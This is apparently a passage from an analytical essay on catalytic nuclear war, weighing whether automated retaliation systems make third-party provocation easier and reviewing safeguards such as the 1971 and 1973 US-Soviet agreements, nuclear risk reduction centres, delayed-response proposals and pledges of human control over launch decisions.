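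These players were the opponent's rivals, so the games do not test whether a third party would use the same weakness to provoke a launch. The games give critics of automation some support because they suggest that caution would not keep people from interfering with these networks. But the groups that launched nuclear attacks in the games were made up of people, which is a reason to worry about relying on human restraint.

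### The case for the machine

Defenders of automation can argue that people panic, get tired and see what they expect to see, while a machine does none of these things unless its designers have built the same mistakes into it. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The Navy's inquiry found that crew members had reported the aircraft descending towards them when the ship's computer showed it climbing. The Federation of American Scientists cites the case as a warning about faster decisions, but the computer was right about whether the aircraft was climbing.

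A catalyst can also predict people. A president's temper, beliefs and feuds are often public, while the details of a trigger rule may be secret. In the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, Johnson argues that leaders in a crisis would assume the worst of their rival and so be less likely to check carefully who had carried out a cyberattack. If he is right, people are least likely to ask who gains from the attack when a catalyst is most likely to act. He adds that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States took seriously a false report of an imminent Soviet attack.

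Designers can make a machine require more evidence than a frightened person would. It could, for example, retaliate only after detecting all of the following: explosions in several cities, matching missile tracks, and hours of silence from the leadership. Neither a forged warning nor a single bomb could satisfy such a rule. A president could adopt the same standard, but might abandon it if an adviser said that missiles would land in eight minutes.

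AI could also improve the evidence. Its supporters expect it to reduce false alarms and missed attacks, for example by helping to distinguish missiles from space debris or reflected sunlight, the cause of Petrov's false alarm. Even O'Brien wants it to sort intelligence. In 1962, the CIA had photographs of a Soviet ship loading at a naval base that stored nuclear warheads and later unloading in Cuba, but analysts did not put the evidence together until January 1963, after the crisis had ended. But a government can use AI to get better information without letting the software order a launch. The Federation of American Scientists rates software that detects forged signals as high risk if it is badly designed and connected to an automated retaliation trigger.

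One argument for automation is that a leader who knows retaliation will follow even if he dies can wait before deciding whether to launch. According to Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, Perimeter was meant to relieve Soviet leaders of the pressure to use their weapons or lose them after an ambiguous warning.

A short calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Let r be the leader's estimate of the chance that the warning is real, M the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake, and K the extra harm, in his eyes, of suffering a real attack without being able to retaliate. Firing at once then seems better than waiting if

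rK > (1 − r)M, or r > M / (M + K).

Suppose he values both M and K at 100. He will fire if he thinks the warning is more than 50 per cent likely to be real. Now suppose an automated system would retaliate for him with probability 0.9, which cuts K to 10. He will now fire only if he is more than 91 per cent sure the warning is real. A forger who could make him 70 per cent sure could make him launch in the first case but not the second.

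This is a serious answer to the critics because, if it is right, the automated system makes the war harder to provoke. There is little evidence about whether it works in practice. Perimeter entered service in 1985, so it could not have contributed to the peaceful end of Petrov's alarm in 1983. It existed when the Norwegian rocket appeared on Russian radars in 1995, but nobody has shown that it made Yeltsin more patient.

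The system also gives the catalyst a second way to start a war. In the earlier example of a bomb near Moscow, the chance of an automated launch was 1.8 per cent if the officers could refuse and 18 per cent if nobody had to consent. A system like Perimeter therefore reduces the risk from a catalyst that can only forge a warning, but may increase the risk from one that has a bomb. Far more groups could attempt a forgery than could obtain a bomb, but a bomb would be much more convincing.

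Leaders may well keep the final launch decision for themselves. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, militaries are adopting AI quickly, but not for nuclear decisions. In China, for example, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a nuclear launch. But in an article for the Arms Control Association, the retired American general Jack Shanahan worries that software used before the decision may give leaders false confidence in their information, even if a human still gives the order.

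### Which designs are easy to exploit

The two sides often have different machines in mind. The following table compares how five arrangements fare against two kinds of catalyst, one that can forge a warning and one that has a single bomb to smuggle in.

| Arrangement | Forged warning | One smuggled bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Warning data trigger an automatic launch | Enough, if it deceives the software | Not enough without a missile track |
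| An explosion and lost contact trigger an automatic launch | Not enough | Enough, if contact also fails |
| The same conditions, but officers can refuse | Not enough | Officers must also consent |
| Many explosions, missile tracks and a long wait trigger an automatic launch | Not enough | Not enough |
| A president decides under launch on warning | Enough, if it convinces the president in minutes | The president can investigate first |

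The critics are right that a system that launches automatically on warning data is easier to exploit than a president. A president is easy to deceive because there is so little time to decide, and the automatic system has the same short deadline but no chance of refusing to launch. The critics are also right about a system that responds to nuclear explosions without any officers involved, at least when the catalyst has a bomb. The president in the last row could spend weeks finding out whose bomb it was, while the machine would fire within an hour or so of losing contact.

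Defenders of automated retaliation are right that a slow and demanding rule would be harder to exploit than a hurried president. Russia's Perimeter system, with officers who can refuse to launch, is probably also harder to exploit if the third party has no nuclear weapon and the system makes leaders feel less pressure to launch quickly. The last condition matters because automation usually adds a way to launch without removing the old one. Russian leaders can still order a launch on warning, so the third party could ignore Perimeter and try to deceive them directly.

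The governments most attracted to automation are unlikely to choose the slow rule. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green expect automation to appeal most to states that fear losing their weapons or leaders in a first strike. Such a state cannot easily wait for many explosions, because it doubts that enough of its forces would survive them. Horowitz and his coauthors also report that Chinese officials worried more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm, while American officials had the opposite priority. A state that shared the Chinese concern would want a rule that needed less evidence, which would also make the catalyst's task easier. A state whose submarines could survive any attack could adopt the slow rule, but it could just as easily give its surviving leaders time to decide.

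## Safeguards against being provoked by a third party

If a third party sets off a nuclear bomb to start a war between two rivals, the country that is blamed wants to prove its innocence, and the victim wants to avoid retaliating against the wrong country. This shared interest led the United States and the Soviet Union to agree on ways to communicate before retaliating.

### The agreements of 1971 and 1973

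The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on nuclear accidents in September 1971. The text, published by the U.S. Department of State as *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, requires each side to notify the other at once of an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that may involve a nuclear explosion and could lead to war. Each must also report unidentified objects detected by its warning systems, and signs of interference with those systems or their communications, if these could create a risk of war. After other unexplained nuclear incidents, each must act in a way that reduces the chance of being misunderstood, and may ask the other for information. Urgent messages go over the hotline between Washington and Moscow.

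The negotiators were thinking mainly of technical faults, human error and unauthorised acts. They did not mention third parties, but the word "unexplained" fits a bomb set off by a third party to provoke a war, and the clause on interference would cover an intruder who planted false signs of an attack in a warning system.

The weakness is that a government must make the call when it most distrusts the recipient. If it reported an intruder in its warning network, it would reveal to its main suspect that it had detected the intrusion, and perhaps that its sensors were unreliable. The agreement sets no penalty for not calling.

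Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a second agreement in June 1973 that deals directly with other countries. Article IV of the *Agreement on the prevention of nuclear war* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1974) requires the United States and the Soviet Union to "immediately enter into urgent consultations" if relations between other countries seem to risk a nuclear war between the two powers. They must also consult if the risk arises from their own relations, as it would after an anonymous attack that one blamed on the other. The agreement does not affect the right of self-defence or any alliance obligations.

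Henry Kissinger, who negotiated the 1973 Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, later called it somewhat banal. He valued it mainly as a legal argument against Soviet moves on NATO, the Middle East or China. Four months after the signing, a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours brought the superpowers close to direct conflict. The duty to consult did not prevent that crisis, although the two governments kept exchanging messages and did not fight each other.

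### Nunn's study and the centres of 1987

Senator Sam Nunn of Georgia took catalytic war more seriously than the negotiators had. In a Senate speech on 13 May 1982, he said he had asked General Richard Ellis, the head of Strategic Air Command, on 10 March 1981 to study how the superpowers might stumble into a nuclear exchange (Congressional Record, *Excerpt from Senate Debate of S. 2248, DOD Authorization for FY 83*, 1982). His questions included whether American and Soviet commanders could each identify the source of an attack by a third party.

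Ellis set up a study group, and Nunn went to the command's headquarters in Omaha that July to discuss its results. The study was classified, but Nunn said its main finding was that both superpowers had to dramatically improve their warning systems and their ability to tell what kind of attack was under way in order to cope with a third party's nuclear device. The group had also looked at ways of delivering a bomb without the usual aircraft or missiles.

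This is Nunn's own account, given while he was promoting an amendment. But he named the general, gave the date of his letter and urged that members of two Senate committees be briefed on the findings, which he is unlikely to have done if the study did not exist. His account is good evidence that the command examined the problem, but not that it thought such an attack likely. Nunn thought it more likely than a planned Soviet surprise strike.

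The Senate accepted Nunn's amendment, which John Warner and six other senators co-sponsored. It told the Defense Department to evaluate ideas including a multinational military centre for "monitoring and containing nuclear weapons used by third parties or terrorist groups", a forum where the superpowers could share information about such weapons, a better hotline, and measures to give each side more warning time. Nunn argued that a joint ability to trace an attack would deter anyone hoping to provoke a confrontation. In the earlier formula, this ability would raise q, the chance of exposure, and lower p, the chance of success.

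Third parties became less prominent as the proposal for nuclear risk reduction centres developed. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes a 1983 report by a working group that Senators Nunn and Warner had set up. The report proposed centres that would watch around the clock for events that might lead to nuclear incidents, keep the United States and the Soviet Union in contact during an act of nuclear terrorism, and host talks on doctrine and forces. A 1984 Senate resolution listed terrorists and state-sponsored threats alongside misjudgement, miscalculation and misunderstanding. The agreement the two governments signed in September 1987 mentions only "misinterpretation, miscalculation, or accident".

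The centres that opened in 1988 were also more modest. The Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* explains that they mainly exchange the notices that arms control agreements require, such as advance warning of missile launches, and were not meant to manage crises. Either side may also send other messages as a gesture of goodwill.

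Some American commentators suspected the Reagan administration of narrowing the proposal so that Congress would have less influence over the negotiations. But according to CIA reports that Gottemoeller and Zhukov cite, the American delegation suggested various roles for the centres, and the Soviet delegation insisted on limiting them to strictly nuclear matters. That explains why the centres did not cover ordinary military exercises, but not why they lost their role in nuclear terrorism. The Soviet Union mainly feared a direct war with the United States, which may be part of the reason. Fear of a third-party attack helps explain why Nunn started work on the proposal, but it had much less influence on what the governments built.

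### What a trusted channel can do

The centres do protect against a catalyst by making it hard to impersonate a government, and this protection is strong. The 1987 agreement provided for machines that combined each message with random data from floppy disks, and each government supplied the necessary keys through its embassy. An outsider without the keys could hardly have composed a message that made sense when decoded. Staff also test the line with human contact every two hours. The hoax call to Pakistan's president in 2008 would have failed if both governments had accepted threats of war only through a channel like this one.

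The American centre proved useful on 11 September 2001. The United States had raised the alert level of its forces, and the Pentagon's military link to Moscow was down. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the centre to tell Russia that the alert was "not directed at Russia". His message addressed a danger in any catalytic scheme, that the victim's precautions will alarm its rival. This was an easier case than most, though, because the United States did not suspect Russia, and Vladimir Putin was the first foreign leader to call President Bush and offer help.

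Gottemoeller and Zhukov also think Russia would have avoided the alarm over the Norwegian rocket in 1995 if Norway's notice had gone through the Russian centre, which is in the defence ministry. This is plausible, although the ministry could still have failed to get the message to the radar crews. They admit there is little public evidence on whether the centres have prevented any escalation.

A secure channel can confirm who sent a message but not whether it is true, so a country denying an attack also needs to provide evidence, such as forensic records of a bomb's material. The forum Nunn proposed for sharing information on third parties' weapons might have supplied such evidence, but the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres mostly exchange notices about American and Russian forces.

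Other countries could set up similar centres. Gottemoeller and Zhukov mention a proposal for them in India, Pakistan and China. India and Pakistan already notify each other of ballistic missile tests, so they have some practice.

### More time to decide

A forged warning of a missile attack works only if the victim fires before it notices that nothing has landed. In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (Carnegie Endowment, 2019), James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, proposed a policy he calls "decide under attack" to get around this deadline.

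Under Winnefeld's proposal, a president who was unsure about a warning could order a response that would start only after a few hours. Submarines, bombers already in the air and any surviving land-based missiles would carry it out. The president would cancel the order if the warning proved false, and could change it in light of better information if the attack was real. If the attack killed the president, the forces would still retaliate. A president who was certain of an attack could still order the forces to fire at once.

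Winnefeld describes two possible disasters. A president might doubt a real attack and do nothing, or might launch in response to a false warning. He thinks both are more likely if leaders believe they must launch immediately or not at all. He mentions that a malicious actor might have produced the false warning, so his argument covers deliberate deception as well as accidents.

The delay would help less against a smuggled bomb, because a few hours would rarely be enough to identify who was responsible. In that case, though, the president could wait for the investigators without giving any order.

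Winnefeld concedes that his option could fail if a false warning led to a delayed order and then either the whole command system collapsed or the president was incapacitated with no successor available. He calls the odds minuscule. That is surely right if these events are unrelated accidents, but a third party could try to cause both the false warning and the breakdown in command.

Suppose, with assumed numbers, that a president facing a forged warning would launch immediately with probability 0.1. If he had Winnefeld's option, he would never launch immediately, but he would give a delayed order with probability 0.5, since it would seem less dangerous. If cancellation failed one time in a hundred, the chance of a mistaken war would be

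0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005.

War is twenty times less likely with the option than without it. The option lowers the risk as long as cancellation fails less than 20% of the time. A third party that could also kill the president or cut his communications might raise the failure rate to 30%. The chance of war would then be 15%, which is higher than without the option.

Reversing the default, so that the forces stood down unless a second order arrived, would remove this danger. But a rival could then prevent retaliation by killing the leadership before it sent that order. Winnefeld's choice protects deterrence but is somewhat less safe, though the added risk is small if the catalyst can only forge a warning.

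Another proposal would let a government reverse its decision even later, after launch. In 1990, Nunn wanted the Pentagon to develop ways of recalling or destroying missiles in flight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Asks U.S.-Soviet ‘Fail-Safe Review’ to Avert an Unwarranted Missile Launch*. If American missiles left ten minutes after a false warning and took half an hour to arrive, they would still be about ten minutes from their targets when the expected Soviet warheads failed to land.

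The Air Force and Navy objected that an enemy might learn to use the destruct mechanism to neutralise an American strike. Nunn replied that a country planning a missile shield over itself could surely design a secure link to its own missiles. A code could protect such a link, because both ends would belong to the same government. The harder problem is that the rival would see the missiles coming and might launch its own before the Americans destroyed theirs.

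### Promises of human control

More recent commitments are meant to ensure that a person makes the decision to retaliate. They differ in what they cover and whom they bind.

| Commitment | What it promises | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|
| Joint paper by the United States, Britain and France, 2022 | "Human control and involvement" in actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions | The three governments, politically |
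| Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, November 2024 | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The United States and China, politically |
| US defence authorisation act, December 2024 | AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear orders | The US government, as a statement of policy |
| UN General Assembly resolution, late 2025 | A call for human control over nuclear command systems that use AI | Nobody |

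The three allies made their promise in a paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The promise goes further than the one Biden and Xi made in Lima because it covers the actions that inform a decision as well as the decision itself. This matters because a third party that forges sensor data is attacking the information behind the decision. But a government could keep a person "involved" at that stage by having them merely watch software interpret the data.

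The American law sets a policy but does not make violating it a crime. In 2023, members of Congress introduced a stronger bill, which would have barred federal spending on systems that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. It lapsed when that Congress ended.

More than a hundred states voted for the General Assembly resolution, but the United States and Russia voted against it, so it has little influence over the two countries with the largest arsenals. Their votes don't show that either wants machines to launch nuclear weapons, since a government may simply not want the United Nations to discuss its command system.

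Waslekar (2025), in *A nuclear war started by AI sounds like sci-fiction. It isn’t*, writes that the five biggest nuclear powers informally agree on keeping a "human in the loop". This would include Russia, which, unlike the other four, has made no public commitment to do so. Waslekar calls the claim that none of the five uses AI in its launch systems "true but misleading", because they use it to detect threats and select targets. He expects operators to have five to seven minutes to respond by 2030, down from 10 to 15 now. He gives no source for these figures, but his main point, that the software's recommendations will sway the people who decide, doesn't depend on them.

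Waslekar wants a wider agreement, with shared testing standards, crisis channels and rules against AI that could bypass its operators. He says that until January 2025, Russia refused to discuss reducing nuclear risks unless Ukraine was also on the agenda. In August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz still described the understanding between Washington and Beijing as informal. They recommend a binding ban on automated launch, which more nuclear powers would join and write into their own laws.

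After a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments also agreed to further talks. The channel could help if an AI system attacked a network in one country and the attack seemed to come from the other, because the accused government could quickly deny responsibility and offer its records. It would protect against nuclear provocation only if the officials who answered could reach the people in charge of nuclear forces. It does not oblige either country to keep a person in control.

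### A ban on hacking nuclear command systems

Some specialists want states to promise not to carry out cyber operations against one another's nuclear command systems. In his article for the Modern War Institute, Johnson objects that this would do little to stop interference by non-state groups or by hackers working for a state. A terrorist group would not sign, and a state that secretly hired hackers could sign and deny any involvement.

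A ban on intrusions into command networks would not stop a third party determined to provoke a war, but it might help the victim work out who was responsible for an intrusion. Suppose, for illustration, that a government finds 20 intrusions a year, 18 by its rival and two by third parties. The rival is then behind 90 per cent of them. If a ban cut the rival's intrusions to two and third parties still made two, the rival's share would fall to 50 per cent, and the government would have more reason to investigate before blaming it.

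An agreement not to hack into each other's command networks works only if the rival mostly keeps its promise and the victim of an intrusion knows it. Cheating would make matters worse, because an intrusion would look more like preparation for war once both sides had agreed to forbid such spying. States also have a strong motive to cheat, because a rival's command network may be the best place to learn whether that rival is about to attack. Neither side could easily inspect the other's hacking units.

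Johnson prefers to make the systems themselves more resistant by protecting them better against cyberattacks, adding backup systems, improving launch procedures and authentication codes, and training staff to contain errors. These measures don't depend on anyone else's good behaviour. He also suggests using social media as an independent check on government assessments in a crisis. This is less convincing, because in one of his own scenarios a third party floods social media with false evidence of missile movements.

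### When nobody is there to answer

Many of these safeguards depend on a person who can receive new information and act on it. A fully automatic system removes that person, so those safeguards lose much of their value.

| Safeguard | If a person decides | If retaliation is fully automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline or risk reduction centre | The rival can deny the attack and offer evidence | Helps only if someone can switch the system off in time |
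| Advance notice of a missile launch | Officers can recognise a harmless rocket | Helps if the system has the notice and can use it |
| Delayed response | The president can cancel | Helps if the rule includes a wait and someone can cancel |
| Ban on hacking command systems | Less interference, and less suspicion of the rival | Less interference, but the system may not consider who did it |
| Forces that can survive an attack | The government can wait for evidence | Designers can afford a slower rule |

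A hotline is still useful before the system is on. The rival could use it to explain an alarming exercise, which might persuade leaders not to turn the system on, or to turn it off again. Once a system that responds to warning data was running, the rival would have only minutes to send a message, have it translated and find someone with the authority to intervene.

The 1987 agreement requires each country to put its centre in its capital, so a bomb that destroyed the leadership, and so helped to meet the conditions of a system like Perimeter, might also destroy the centre. The officers in the bunker, if they had a choice, would then decide whether to retaliate without hearing the rival's denial. A protected line to the bunker would help, but a state might hesitate to give a possible attacker a way to talk its surviving officers out of retaliating.

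The safeguard most likely to survive a decapitation attack is one built into the system, such as a long delay before retaliation or a requirement that officers consent to it. Governments would have to choose the safeguard before a crisis and keep it even when they became afraid.

### Why automation is hard to verify

Schwartz and Horowitz think that compliance with a ban on automated launch would be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to verify. An automated missile looks the same as one that waits for a human order. Older nuclear agreements limited things that people could count. Under New START, their last treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, and satellites and inspectors could check many of the missiles concerned.

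Inspectors could watch an officer turn a key, but they could not be sure that the missiles had no other way to receive a launch order. A government could also install new software after the inspectors left, or give its officers standing orders to approve every launch. Inspectors are also unlikely to see the code that controls the forces.

Evidence of automation would be easier to obtain than evidence of its absence. A defector or an intercepted message might reveal a hidden system, but failing to find one for years would prove little. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that states threaten in advance to impose sanctions or other penalties if their intelligence agencies discover such a system. But states may bluff about having one, so even a state's own admission would need to be verified.

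Supporters of a formal promise to keep nuclear launch under human control argue that it would give governments more to lose by cheating, and that stronger second-strike forces would reduce the temptation to automate retaliation. A government also has a reason to keep its own promise even if it cannot check anyone else's, because human control can protect it from provocation by a third party whatever its rival has done.
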